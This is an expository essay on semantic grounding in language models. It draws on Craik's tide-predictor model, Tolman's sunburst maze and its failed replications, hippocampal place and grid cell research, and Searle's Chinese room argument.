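# Whether representations in artificial systems are semantically grounded

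## What it means for a machine's internal state to be about something

A representation is an internal state that stands for something and can be correct or incorrect about it. Psychologists and neuroscientists use representations to explain much of what people and animals do, and engineers describe artificial neural networks in the same terms. The problem of semantic grounding is to explain what, if anything, connects such a state to the thing it stands for. This is an old problem about minds, but it is more acute for machines because people build them, choose their training data and read their output, and so may have supplied any meaning they find there.

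A language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting how a passage continues. Asked for the capital of Poland, it computes many intermediate values and answers "Warsaw". Were any of those values, or any pattern among them, about the city? Or did they only reflect how the word "Warsaw" is used in English text, so that the word is connected to the city only when a person reads it? A correct answer doesn't settle this, because someone could find the same word in a printed list of capitals, which has no internal states.

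### Representation, content and vehicle

The content of a representation is what it is about, such as Warsaw, or what it represents as true, such as that Warsaw is the capital of Poland. Its vehicle is the physical or computational state that carries the content. Ink on a page and the firing of brain cells can carry the same content. In a language model, the vehicle might be the activity of a single unit, a pattern across thousands of units, or a region in the space of possible patterns. The philosopher Fintan Mallory argues against tying vehicles to any one of these, according to Sprevak and Fallon's *Intro to the Symposium*, which opens a collection of papers on representation in brains and AI. Anyone who claims that a model represents Warsaw has to say which state does so and why that state is about Warsaw, and good evidence on one point can leave the other unresolved.

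Unlike an ordinary effect, a representation can be wrong. For example, cells in the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes, respond to edges in the scene. When people look at the Kanizsa triangle, a drawing of three discs with wedges cut out, they see the edges of a white triangle that nobody drew. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) uses this as a case of misrepresentation, because the edge cells become active and represent an edge that isn't there. Their firing has causes like any other event in the body, so calling it a mistake presupposes a standard that it failed to meet. Most current theories take that standard from the cells' function, meaning what they are supposed to do, and usually explain this function by the effects for which evolution or learning kept the cells.

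If a language model answers "Kraków" when asked for the capital of Poland, its answer is false, but its internal states may not have misrepresented Poland. They did so only if one of them represented Kraków as the capital. An internal state may instead have represented the correct capital, and a later stage of the computation introduced the error. It is also possible that no state represented any city, and the model produced "Kraków" because that word was statistically more likely than the correct one.

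### Original and derived content

A thin black line on a printed map of Warsaw stands for a street because mapmakers and readers follow a convention. Without people who know the convention, the line would be only ink. The map's content is derived, meaning that it comes from interpreters or conventions. By contrast, animals used the activity of edge-detecting cells in the visual cortex to find food long before any scientist recorded from one, and if that activity is about edges, it is so independently of anyone's interpretation. Philosophers call this kind of content original, or intrinsic.

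Accounts differ on where the line falls between the map and the neuron. Sprevak and Fallon define derived content as content that depends on external interpreters and social conventions, which would put a spoken sentence with the map. Coelho Mollo and Millière put it with the neuron. An uttered sentence gets its meaning from the speaker's beliefs and intentions, so it is not a basic representation, but on their view it has that meaning whether or not anyone else interprets it. Their examples of merely extrinsic meaning are words that ants trace in the sand by accident and the output of a random sentence generator.

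Any link a language model has to Warsaw runs through texts that people wrote, but this alone does not show that the model's content is derived. Someone who has never been to Poland also gets every thought about Warsaw from what other people said or wrote, and those thoughts are still about Warsaw. A photocopy of a map depends on people too, yet nobody credits it with content of its own. A theory of content has to explain what the person has that the photocopy lacks before one can ask whether a language model has it.

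### How language models work and how they are trained

A neural network consists of layers of simple units joined by numerical weights. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds the products and passes the sum through a fixed function *f*:

output = *f*(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

A layer's activation vector for a given input is the list of all the layer's outputs. A list of *n* numbers also marks a point in *n*-dimensional space, so researchers speak of distances and directions among activation vectors. After training, the weights stay fixed, but the activation vectors change with every input, so a question about Portugal produces different vectors from a question about Poland. If anything in the model stands for Warsaw while it answers the question about Poland, the obvious candidate is an activation vector, or some part or pattern of one.

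Millière and Buckner (2026) explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models* how a language model processes text. The model first splits a passage into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector. In a transformer, the dominant design, every layer then revises these vectors by mixing in information from other tokens, giving more weight to those that are relevant in the context. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", the vector for "it" can take in information from "class". The last layer turns the result into a probability for each possible next token.

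Pretraining is the first and longest phase. The network starts with random weights and receives text from websites, books and other sources, often trillions of words. At each position it assigns a probability to the token that in fact follows, and its loss there is the negative logarithm of that probability:

loss = −log P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

If the text reads "The capital of Poland is Warsaw" and the network gives "Warsaw" a probability of 0.2, the loss (in natural logarithms) is about 1.6; at 0.9 it is about 0.1. An optimisation algorithm then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over the whole corpus. Although nobody tells the network what Warsaw is, tokens that occur in similar contexts end up with vectors close together, so "Warsaw" lies nearer to "Prague" than to "butter". The arrangement reflects how people use the words.

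Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Engineers then fine-tune it, usually starting with examples of instructions and good responses. Next they train it on preferences. People mark the better of two answers, and a separate reward model learns to predict their choices. Engineers then adjust the language model to favour answers that the reward model scores highly, while keeping it close to its earlier behaviour. A newer method, direct preference optimisation, skips the reward model and raises the probability of the preferred answers directly. For mathematics or programming, an automatic check can replace the human judge. Fine-tuning also introduces a new standard of correctness. In pretraining, a continuation is right if it matches the text, even where the text is false, but when judges rank answers by accuracy, an answer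 about Poland has to be true of Poland.

Millière and Buckner warn against what they call the redescription fallacy, which is inferring from "the network learned by predicting tokens" that "all it does is predict tokens". A system's training objective does not fully describe what the system learned to do. Recognising the fallacy removes a bad argument against the network's internal states having content, but does not show that they do.

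### Five senses of grounding

The word "grounding" causes trouble of its own, because researchers use it for several relations. Coelho Mollo and Millière separate five:

- Referential grounding is whatever connects a representation to the thing in the world that it is about, as both the word "Paris" and a map of Paris connect to the city.
- Sensorimotor grounding connects a word or concept to representations of perception and movement. For "football" these might be the movement of kicking, the sight of a pitch and the sound of a struck ball.
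- Relational grounding connects words to other words. A learner who accepts that bachelors are unmarried males has grounded "bachelor" in this way.
- Communicative grounding is the work that speakers do to reach a common understanding, for instance when one asks the other to repeat a garbled remark.
- Epistemic grounding connects language to a store of information. MYCIN, a program from the 1970s, searched a base of medical rules to diagnose blood infections.

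The question about Warsaw is about referential grounding, as Coelho Mollo and Millière argue by elimination. Relational grounding only connects words to other words. A knowledge base consists of further representations whose own content needs explaining, and two speakers can only coordinate on meanings that their thoughts and words already have. A link from "football" to an image of a pitch does not explain what makes the image an image of a pitch. Coelho Mollo and Millière allow an exception for logical words such as "and", whose meaning may consist entirely in the inferences they license, but "Warsaw" is not a logical word. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, thinks their wider solution fails but accepts this step.

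The elimination is least convincing for sensorimotor grounding. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who in 1990 named the symbol grounding problem of how a machine's symbols could have meaning of their own, treats sensorimotor capacity as central. He proposed to connect symbols to representations that preserve the shape an object projects onto a sensory surface, and to others that pick out the features used to sort objects into categories. This chain begins with an object acting on a sense organ, so it connects the symbols to something other than more representations. The definition of sensorimotor grounding has since widened to include this link. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) describes it as also covering direct contact between sensors and the world. Excluding that kind of contact requires a different argument, which Coelho Mollo and Millière give in a later post on their paper.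 They argue that a model that takes in pixels still needs the right learning history before its states represent anything beyond patterns of pixels. If that is right, sensors are one possible route to referential grounding, and it remains open how much they add to what text already provides.

A more radical doubt is whether reference deserves the attention. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) raises the possibility that language models would succeed just as well without it. Coelho Mollo and Millière can answer that they never offered grounding as the explanation of good performance. Simple organisms have states with content, and a complex system might produce impressive output without any such states. But philosophers posit representations because they explain things, so content that made no difference to any explanation of what a model does would be hard to defend.

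### Content without understanding or consciousness

Even if a model has an internal state about Warsaw, it may not understand what a city is or have a mind. Edge cells represent edges, but nobody thinks they know anything about edges. Coelho Mollo and Millière limit their claim to internal states and the outputs these help produce, and they say explicitly that content does not entail understanding or consciousness. Belief also requires more than content. Millière and Buckner cite Goldstein and Levinstein, who find good evidence that language models have representations but take the models' unstable answers across different prompts as evidence against stable beliefs. Sceptics about machine consciousness point to missing feedback loops or the lack of a living body, but neither would show that a state is not about Warsaw.

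Millière and Buckner mention a view, which they attribute to Krakauer, that an internal state genuinely represents something only if it is used in conscious, deliberate thought, such as planning or imagining, without a stimulus present. This standard excludes a language model's states, but it also excludes cells that detect edges, and most work on the question uses "representation" in a weaker sense.

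### What would count as evidence

Machine-learning papers often use the word "representation" too loosely, applying it to any intermediate state of a network. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the most permissive of three levels at which scientists use the term. At that level, any non-constant function of some data represents the data, and a person's heart rate represents how excited they are. This lets engineers study the mathematical properties of a layer without arguing over whether it "really" represents. But it gives them no way to identify misrepresentation. Someone wearing prism glasses that flip the image reaches left for an object on the right, even though their visual system carries as much information about the scene as before. It also doesn't determine what a state represents, since the activity of an edge cell correlates with an edge in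 the image, a boundary between two objects and a scrap of texture. A paper that reports a "representation" of cities may therefore have found only a correlation.

According to Millière and Buckner, theories of content have converged on two conditions for a state to represent something. The state must reliably carry information about that thing, and the system must use the information, so that changing the state would change behaviour in an intelligible way. Theories usually add that the state must have a function, which allows for error because the state can fail to perform it. Some also appeal to structural correspondence, in which relations among internal states preserve relations among the things they are mapped to, as distances on a map preserve distances between streets.

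No single kind of evidence can test all of these conditions. Animal experiments can test whether behaviour depends on a stored structure, for example when a rat takes a route it has never run, but behaviour alone does not reveal which internal state carries the content. Thought experiments and mathematical proofs help assess whether text could supply the required information about the world. Conceptual analysis addresses which conditions are necessary and what makes a state mistaken. Measurement can test for information and, in favourable cases, structural correspondence. Its main tool is the probe, a small separate model that researchers train to predict a property from activation vectors. Researchers test exploitation through intervention, deliberately changing an internal state to see how the output changes. Tests on new tasks show whether the structure a system exploits still holds outside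 the cases that training covered. Function is the hardest condition to observe. If a state's function depends on why training kept it, inspecting the finished network cannot establish that function, and the evidence has to come from the training history.

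## Craik's inner models and Tolman's maze experiments

In 1943 the psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested that brains contain working models of the world. He had a theory of how internal states could stand for things, but hardly any data. In the same decade Edward Tolman, a psychologist at the University of California, argued from plenty of experimental data on rats that animals learn the layout of a maze and not only a series of turns, though it is less clear that he had a theory of representation. Both ideas keep coming up in arguments about whether artificial networks represent anything.

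### Thinking as work on a model

Craik (1943), in *The Nature of Explanation*, starts from the power of thought to predict events. Suppose an engineer wants to know whether a planned bridge will carry a train. She translates the girders and the load into numbers, derives other numbers from them, and translates the result back into the world by building the bridge or changing the design. She learns from her reasoning roughly what she would have learned by building the bridge and sending a train across it.

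Craik thought these three steps could happen without a mind, because calculating machines and the devices that aimed anti-aircraft guns also went through them. He proposed that the nervous system works the same way, with the sense organs translating events into patterns of neural activity, these patterns exciting others, and the outcome driving the muscles. An animal that "carries a 'small-scale model' of external reality and of its own possible actions" can try out alternatives and react to a danger before it arrives.

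By a model he meant any physical or chemical system whose "relation-structure" is similar to that of the process it imitates. He was careful to add that this is nothing mysterious. The model is a physical thing that works in the same way as the process, in whatever respects matter at the time, and it need not look like it. His main example is Lord Kelvin's tide predictor. The Moon and the Sun make the sea rise and fall at regular intervals, so the water level at a port is roughly a sum of oscillations:

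h(t) = h₀ + A₁ cos(ω₁t + φ₁) + A₂ cos(ω₂t + φ₂) + …

Here h₀ is the mean level, and A, ω and φ give the size, speed and starting point of each oscillation. Kelvin's machine has a pulley for each term. Gears move each pulley up and down at the right speed, and a crank sets how far it moves. A single cord runs over and under all the pulleys, so its free end moves in proportion to the sum of their movements, and a pen at that end draws the curve.

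At a given port, the Moon's main oscillation might have an amplitude of 2 metres and a period of 12.42 hours, and the Sun's an amplitude of 0.7 metres and a period of 12 hours. When both pulleys reach the top together, the pen marks a high tide 2.7 metres above the mean. The pulleys then drift out of step, and about a week later one is at the top while the other is at the bottom, so high tide reaches only 1.3 metres. The machine contains no water, but it reproduces the fortnightly cycle of large spring tides and small neap tides.

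### What makes it a model of one thing

Shared relation-structure is symmetric. If the machine works like the tide, the tide works like the machine, but nobody would say that the sea represents the pulleys. Craik noticed this symmetry and wrote that the only logical difference between a model and what it models is that the model is cheaper, quicker or more convenient. For example, shipbuilders tested the design of the liner *Queen Mary* on a small model in a tank, but nobody would use a liner to test the design of a toy boat. This difference reasonably explains why people use one of two matching systems to learn about the other, but it doesn't explain which of the many systems that match a model is the one it is about.

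Matching systems are easy to find, and Craik gave examples from inorganic nature, such as a pool emptying and an electrified cat's fur losing its charge. These processes match, but the pool does not represent the cat's fur. Craik thought that such matter lacks sensitive receptors and a system of communication like the nervous system, which suggests that he did not consider a parallel enough for symbolism to function. But he never explained how receptors and nerves would determine what a symbol represents. He also required "unique determination", because a symbol that represents two distinct types of thing is liable to mislead. The requirement is sensible, but he did not say what would meet it.

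The gap is clearest when a model is wrong. Suppose the operator of a tide predictor wants the tides at Bristol but sets the Moon's amplitude to 1.5 metres instead of 2. Anyone would say the machine is now wrong about Bristol, but judged by relation-structure alone, it is a good model of some other port, real or possible. It is a bad model of Bristol only if something besides the match makes it a model of Bristol, and here that is the operator's intention. A brain has no operator to determine what its models represent. Craik accepted that every model breaks down somewhere, because a model and its original never share all their properties, but one can say where a model breaks down only after settling what it is a model of.

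Craik wrote that the growth of symbolising power makes more sense in terms of its value for survival than in terms of physics alone. He used this to explain why animals would have inner models. This brought him close to one later account of what such models are about, but he didn't ask whether the same history could settle that question. Decades later, the psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird complained that psychologists still ignored what makes a mental entity a representation of something, in a passage that Farnam Street's *The Nature of Explanation* quotes in discussing Craik's book.

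Craik also admitted that the physiological evidence for his hypothesis was scanty. The better evidence at the time came from watching rats.

### Learning that shows only when there is a reason to use it

Many American psychologists of the period explained learning in terms of links between stimuli and responses. When a rat turns left at a junction and finds food, the reward strengthens the link between the sight of that junction and the turn. A rat that runs a maze perfectly has learned a chain of such links. On this view, the rat doesn't need to know where the food is or that there is any.

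Hugh Blodgett (1929), in *The Effect of the Introduction of Reward upon the Maze Performance of Rats*, ran hungry rats through a maze once a day. One group found food at the end from the first day, another from the seventh, and a third from the third. In the second and third groups, errors fell very little until the rats first found food, then dropped steeply. Tolman and Charles Honzik (1930), in *Introduction and Removal of Reward, and Maze Performance in Rats*, repeated the experiment in a maze with 14 choice points. One group always found food at the end, another never did, and a third first found it on day 11. By day 12, after a single rewarded run, the third group was making about as few errors as the rats that had found food every day.

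If reward builds the links, one meal should not have as much effect as eleven. The rats had apparently learned a good deal about the maze during the ten days without food, but had no reason to show it. Psychologists call this latent learning. It matters for the question of representation because it separates what an animal has learned from what it currently does. Some internal state carried information about the maze for days without producing the matching behaviour, then began to guide behaviour once the animal had a use for it.

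A stimulus-response theorist can accommodate this. The "unrewarded" rats did get something for reaching the end, if only release from the maze, and that may have been enough to form links between stimuli and responses. The food could then have made the rats more eager to use links they already had. Clark Hull, the school's leading theorist, later revised his theory along these lines, treating the size of a reward as a source of motivation. Textbooks often make the case look more settled than it was. Jensen (2006), in *Behaviorism, Latent Learning, and Cognitive Maps*, reviewed 48 introductory psychology textbooks and found persistent errors in how they described the experiments.

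A more important limitation here is that the rats may not have learned a layout, even if they learned without any reward. A rat that separately remembered, for each junction, which alley was blind and which led on could avoid all the blind alleys as soon as it wanted to. Testing whether a rat knows how places are related requires a problem that it could not solve with these separate memories alone.

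### The sunburst maze

In *Studies in Spatial Learning. I. Orientation and the Short-Cut*, Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish (1946) conceded that their theory had become hard to tell apart from its rivals. Tolman had said that rats acquire expectations, but if "this rat expects food at location L" means only that a hungry rat will run down the path on which it was trained, then "expectation" is just another name for a response tendency. They therefore redefined the phrase to mean that when the rat is hungry and its usual path is blocked, it takes whichever open path points directly to L. The experiment tested whether any rats fit this definition.

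The experimenters trained 56 female rats to cross a round table, run straight ahead through a walled alley, turn left, turn right, and turn right again onto a long path to the food. A 5-watt lamp behind the food box was the only light in the room. Each rat made the full run only five times. For the test, they removed the food box and the last three stretches of the route, blocked the alley, and attached 18 new paths to the table at intervals of 10 degrees. Each rat had six minutes, and its choice counted only when it reached the end of a path.

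Three rats never chose a path. Nineteen of the other 53 (36 percent) took path 6, which ended four inches from where the entrance to the food box had been. If the rats had picked at random among the 12 paths that the experimenters counted, four or five would have taken path 6. The next most popular choice was path 1, at the far right, with nine rats. Only 9 percent took either of the two paths closest to the blocked alley, where a stimulus-response theorist would have expected a rat to repeat its trained response.

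The new definition of expectation describes only what a rat will do, not any internal state. Tolman introduced the term "cognitive map" two years later, in *Cognitive Maps in Rats and Men*, and many readers take that article as the start of representational psychology. Delmore (2025), in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, argues that this reading imposes later psychology on the text and badly distorts it. If he is right, the idea that the rat has an internal map with its own content came more from Tolman's successors than from Tolman.

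### The lamp and the replications

Tolman and colleagues anticipated the objection that the rats simply ran towards the lamp, which stood next to the food throughout training. They agreed that the rats needed the lamp to work out where they were, but denied that the rats had merely learned to approach it. During training a rat faced the lamp on the last stretch, whereas on path 6 the light came from 50 degrees to one side. If rats had learned to approach the light and generalised to this new angle, they should also have taken paths 5 and 7, where the angles were 40 and 60 degrees, but only five rats did.

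This reply also creates a difficulty for the map explanation. *A historical examination of the evidence for cognitive maps* (Kim, 2022) recounts an objection that Gentry and colleagues made in 1947. Paths 5 and 7 also pointed almost at the food, so rats using a map should have clustered around path 6. Instead they preferred path 6 itself and largely ignored its neighbours. Either the rats could distinguish identical-looking paths only 10 degrees apart, or their preference for path 6 was partly luck.

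Gentry's team repeated the experiment, changing only the length of the shorter paths on the left. None of their rats took path 6, and 37.5 percent took path 9 or 10, next to the blocked alley. Moving the lamp or using a much brighter one didn't produce the shortcut either. Tolman's team had predicted that more training would help, since most of their rats had perhaps not yet learned where the food was. Gentry's team added nine more training runs, and still no rat took path 6. In another laboratory, Birch and Korn gave their rats 20 more runs and found that the lamp influenced them more. When they moved it to the opposite side, all the rats that made a final choice went to that side.

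Kim also describes a 1967 experiment suggesting that the turns in the training route influenced which path the rats chose. Tolman's rats had turned right twice and left once on their way to the food, so they may simply have acquired a tendency to turn right. The experimenters trained rats in a maze that gave no view of the outside, and these rats favoured the paths on the right. The preference disappeared when a different training route had equal numbers of left and right turns.

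*Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on* (Duvelle and Grieves, 2026) covers 47 experiments from 13 published studies, including the original. Animals or people took the shortcut more often than chance in 17 percent of the experiments. The most common result, at 32 percent, was a preference for paths next to the training route, and 26 percent showed no preference. Even the successes are weak. One involved four blind rats, and another failed to recur later in the same study.

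Duvelle and Grieves found that the lamp guided choices in only 6 percent of the experiments, so attraction to the light doesn't explain Tolman's result very well either. They point instead to oddities in the original study. The experimenters didn't count the six short paths on the left, and when a rat chose one of these first, they recorded its second choice. The rats came from lines bred for good or poor performance in mazes, which no later team obtained. Ritchie, one of the original authors, came closest with a strain bred from both lines, and he found no significant shortcutting. None of these differences satisfactorily explains the discrepancy.

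People do no better in a virtual version of the maze, which Wilson and Wilson (2018) tested in *Failure to demonstrate short-cutting in a replication and extension*. According to Kim's table of the results, four of the 20 people who had a light above the goal took path 6, compared with one of 20 under even lighting. That difference is small, but when the experimenters moved the light for another group, its members did not systematically choose either the original goal or the light. *Evidence for flexible navigation strategies during spatial learning* (2022) reports three experiments in an identical virtual maze, in which participants mostly followed the trained route or headed for the light. Neither extra landmarks in the distance nor better cues to their own movement helped.

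The human results cast more doubt on the maze as a test than on the existence of mental maps. Most people can sketch their neighbourhood and find a way around a closed road, yet they tend not to take the shortcut in this task. A rat's failure to take it is therefore poor evidence that the rat has no map. The 36 percent success rate is not good evidence that rats have one either, because other laboratories have mostly failed to reproduce it.

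### Shortcuts without maps

Some critics questioned Tolman's contrast between learning places and learning responses. Frank Restle (1957), in *Discrimination of Cues in Mazes*, argued that rats learn to use whatever cues reliably indicate the way, such as sights beyond the maze or the feeling of having turned right, so there is no need to decide whether they learn places or responses. Rats will seem to know places in a room full of landmarks and to have memorised turns in a bare or covered maze. This explains much of the disagreement between laboratories, whose rooms and lighting differed. It explains true shortcuts less well, because the animal has to combine what it learned at separate places.

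Bennett (1996), in *Do Animals Have Cognitive Maps*, distinguished two main definitions of a cognitive map. For Tolman, and later for the neuroscientists John O'Keefe and Lynn Nadel, it is a powerful memory of landmarks that allows an animal to take new shortcuts. For the psychologist Randy Gallistel, it is any representation of space. Bennett argued that no experiment had conclusively shown an animal to have a map in Tolman's sense, because a simpler explanation was always available. The animal might have taken the shortcut before, recognised a familiar landmark from an unfamiliar angle, or used path integration, which means keeping a running total of the distances and directions it has travelled.

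Tolman's own maze shows how far path integration can go. Taking the published dimensions and counting from the centre of the table, a trained rat ran about 36 inches ahead, 18 inches to the left, 18 inches ahead again and 60 inches to the right:

ahead: 36 + 18 = 54 inches
right: 60 − 18 = 42 inches
direction: arctan(42 / 54) ≈ 38 degrees to the right

Path 6 left the table at 40 degrees to the right. A rat that remembered only this total angle would have chosen path 6, without any record of how the places in the maze were related. So the sunburst result would not have required a map, even if it had been easy to repeat.

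It might still have required a representation. The total stands for the direction and distance of the food, and it can be wrong, for instance if someone carries the rat to another spot without its noticing. Bennett's simpler explanations do without a map, but some still involve a less rich representation rather than a bare response. Wang and Spelke (2002) reach a similar position from a review of animals ranging from ants to primates. They argue that much behaviour psychologists had credited to lasting, comprehensive maps depends on representations that change from moment to moment, are centred on the animal and include only part of the surroundings.

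More recent field data provide stronger evidence. *Taking shortcuts in the study of cognitive maps* (Miller, 2021) describes how Harten and colleagues tracked fruit bats from their first flight, so they knew which routes each bat had already flown. The bats took shortcuts both inside their home range and from outside it, and the tracking makes it unlikely that they had flown those routes before. Kim points out that the bats could still have been steering by a landmark the researchers didn't know about, as the rats might have steered by the lamp.

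Dhein (2023) examined the long dispute over whether insects have maps and found that the competing groups largely agree on what it would take for an insect to have one, so their disagreement is not only about the word "map".

### Place cells, grid cells and replay

Behavioural tests don't identify which internal state produces the behaviour. In 1971 O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky reported cells in the rat's hippocampus, a deep brain structure important for memory, that fire mainly when the animal is in a particular place. Williams (2025) explains in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* that place cells for adjacent places tend to have strong excitatory connections to one another and to be active together, so the pattern of connections among the cells corresponds to the pattern of distances among the places. In several models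 of route planning, the network goes "offline", so that its activity no longer follows the animal's current position, and the connections between cells help it identify the shortest route to a goal.

That is very close to what Craik had in mind. The senses set up the pattern, the brain works on it, and the result becomes a movement. The correspondence also has a function here, unlike the parallel between the pool and the cat's fur.

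Grid cells complicate the opposition between maps and path integration. In 2005 Torkel Hafting and colleagues found that each of these cells fires at many places, which form a regular triangular lattice across the floor. The cells are in the entorhinal cortex, which supplies much of the hippocampus's input. Many neuroscientists think that grid cells help the brain add up an animal's movements. If so, the mechanism that Bennett offered as an alternative to a map feeds directly into the hippocampus, where O'Keefe and Nadel located the map. A rat may have both, and path integration may help to build the map.

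The most suggestive recordings come from Brad Pfeiffer and David Foster (2013), who monitored as many as 250 hippocampal neurons at once while rats moved around an open arena. The rats alternated between searching for food at unpredictable spots and returning to a fixed "home" spot. Just before a rat set off, its place cells often fired in a rapid sequence that traced a path across the arena. Before trips home, these paths tended to end at the home spot, even when the rat had not made the trip from that starting point before. It looks as though the rat tried out the route before running it.

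Other findings make this less certain. Anna Gillespie and colleagues (2021) found that replay in a maze task reflected places the rats had visited earlier and not the choice they were about to make, which fits maintaining memories better than planning. Abraham Vollan and colleagues (2025) found that grid cell activity sweeps ahead of a moving rat many times a second, alternating between left and right. The sweeps reach into places the rat has never visited and cannot enter, and those that do can hardly be plans to go there.

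Recording a sequence before a choice doesn't show that the choice depended on it. Shantanu Jadhav and colleagues (2012) used brief electrical stimulation to interrupt the bursts of hippocampal activity in which replay occurs. Their rats did worse on the part of the task that required them to remember which arm of the track they had last visited, but learned the rest normally. Nick Robinson and colleagues (2020) used light to activate small groups of place cells in mice running along a virtual corridor. Activating cells that normally fired near the rewarded spot made the mice lick for the reward more often in the wrong part of the corridor. If those cells represent the rewarded place, the stimulation caused a misrepresentation and the mice acted on it. A sceptic can reply that the cells simply help to trigger licking.

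Duvelle and Grieves say that experiments with hippocampal damage and recordings of head-direction cells further undermine the claim that shortcuts in Tolman's sunburst maze depend on a cognitive map. The neural case for cognitive maps therefore cannot rely on the experiment that made the term popular.

### Maps of things that are not places

In *What Is a Cognitive Map?* (2018), Timothy Behrens and colleagues argue that the same brain system organises many kinds of knowledge, and that its general function is to represent how things are related. An animal that has stored relations in this form can infer some relations it never observed, much as someone who knows two sides of a rectangular block can work out the way across it.

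Two experiments illustrate the idea. Alexandra Constantinescu and colleagues (2016) showed people drawings of birds whose necks and legs could grow or shrink. Each bird is a point in a two-dimensional space of neck length and leg length, and a bird that changes shape moves through that space in some direction. Brain scans showed that activity in the entorhinal cortex varied with this direction, rising and falling six times per full turn, as expected from cells that fire at points on a triangular lattice. The measure is indirect, since a scan averages over thousands of cells. Dmitriy Aronov and colleagues (2017) recorded single cells in rats that used a joystick to raise a tone to a target pitch. Some hippocampal cells fired only at certain pitches, and some of these also acted as place cells when the rat searched for food.

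A single cell can respond to a place in one task and a pitch in another. When a rat moves to a different room, its place cells also change which locations they respond to, seemingly at random. Whatever such a cell represents therefore depends on activity in the rest of the brain and on the animal's surroundings at the time.

### What the map is about

Even within one room there is more than one candidate. Behrens and colleagues discuss a theory on which place cells encode predictions about where the animal will be, and not only where it is now. The theory uses a quantity called the successor representation:

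M(s, s′) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ · 1(sₜ = s′) | s₀ = s ]

M(s, s′) is the number of times an animal now at s can expect to be at s′ in future, with later visits counting for less because γ is between 0 and 1. The function 1(sₜ = s′) equals one when the animal is at s′ at time t and zero otherwise. On this theory, the cell for s′ fires at s in proportion to M(s, s′). In an open room, the places a rat will soon reach are mostly the places near it, so "s′ is near" and "I will soon be at s′" fit the recordings about equally well. The two interpretations differ when there is a wall, because spots on either side of it are close together in space but far apart for an animal that has to walk around it.

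Experiments with walls can thus rule out some candidates, just as moving the lamp can show whether a rat is heading for a light or a place. But each experiment can distinguish only between contents that would lead to different behaviour in that setup. When a rat in the sunburst test ran down path 6 and found no food, its behaviour alone did not show whether it had been wrong about where the food was or right about a direction that no longer led to food.

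Neuroscientists and philosophers disagree about how much evidence is needed to call a brain state a representation. In the collection that Sprevak and Fallon introduce, John Krakauer and William Ramsey argue that researchers gain little by calling a state a representation when they could describe it as a "causal mediator", a link in the chain from stimulus to behaviour. They want evidence of how later, more complex operations use the state. Kenneth Aizawa replies, in effect, that scientists often infer hidden states because these best explain the behaviour they see, and that they can infer representations in the same way. Daniel Burnston and Tomás Ryan think the search for representations has focused too much on what single neurons signal. They would look instead for structures, in whatever physical form, that govern the behaviour of the whole animal.

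Latent learning and the bats' shortcuts are good evidence for Aizawa's kind of inference. A fixed chain of trained responses does not explain how an animal can take a route it has never taken before, and researchers now test artificial agents with detours and shortcuts for the same reason. Such flexible behaviour makes it reasonable to posit a stored structure that the animal can use for more than one purpose, but it does not settle what the structure is about. The operator of Craik's tide predictor settled what it was about. For an animal, a theory of content has to find something in the animal, its history or its surroundings that can settle this instead.

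## Thought experiments and proofs about learning meaning from text alone

Unlike Craik's tide predictor, a language model has no operator to settle what its states are about, and during text-only pretraining it receives only strings of tokens. Three well-known thought experiments are meant to show that no system in this position could get meaning from its input. John Searle's is about understanding, Stevan Harnad's is about what a computer's internal symbols mean, and Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's is about what anyone could learn from text. A reply that defeats one may therefore not answer the others, though people often treat the three as one argument.

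### Searle's Chinese room

*Minds, brains, and programs* (Searle, 1980) responds to programs that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote to answer questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned, and he storms out without paying. The story doesn't mention whether he ate the hamburger, but such a program can answer that he didn't, because it contains information about what usually happens in restaurants. Some researchers held that a program like this literally understands the story.

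Searle imagined doing the program's work himself. He sits in a locked room with a batch of Chinese writing, which he can't read or even tell apart from Japanese. People outside pass in a second batch and then a third, along with rules in English for matching the symbols by their shapes and handing others back. Unknown to him, the three batches are the information about restaurants, a story and some questions. After a while his replies are as good as a native speaker's, yet he has no idea that they are replies, let alone that they concern hamburgers. The argument has two premises:

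1. If running the right program were enough for understanding Chinese, whoever ran it would understand Chinese.
2. Searle runs the program and does not understand Chinese.
3. So running the right program is not enough.

Searle thought that machines can think, since he regarded brains as machines, and he allowed that an artefact with the same causal powers as a brain could think too. But he denied that anything understands merely because it runs a program. He also held that a computer's symbols don't symbolise anything, and that any meaning they seem to have is in the minds of the people who program and use the computer. This amounts to saying that all of a computer's content is derived.

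The best-known objection is the systems reply. The man is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book, the paper and the stored symbols, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise all of it and work outdoors. The system would then be a part of him, so if he understood no Chinese, nothing in him did either. This inference is weak, because a part can have a property that the whole lacks. Searle's better answer was that even if the man now contained a Chinese subsystem, it would know only that one squiggle follows another, whereas his English subsystem knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers. But this asserts, without argument, what defenders of the systems reply deny. Searle also warned that inputs, outputs and a program in between are easy to find, since one can describe even a stomach as processing information. It is fair to require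 that any theory of content exclude such cases.

According to the robot reply, the computer would understand if it controlled a body with a camera, arms and legs. Searle first pointed out that this concedes his main point, since it adds causal relations with the world to the manipulation of symbols. He then imagined himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives come from the camera and some of those he hands out move the limbs, but he knows neither fact and still understands nothing. As an argument about understanding, this is as strong as the original, but it is much weaker as an argument about content, since content does not require understanding. If one squiggle arrives only when a hamburger is in front of the camera, and it makes the arm reach out, it may well be about the hamburger even if Searle doesn't know it.

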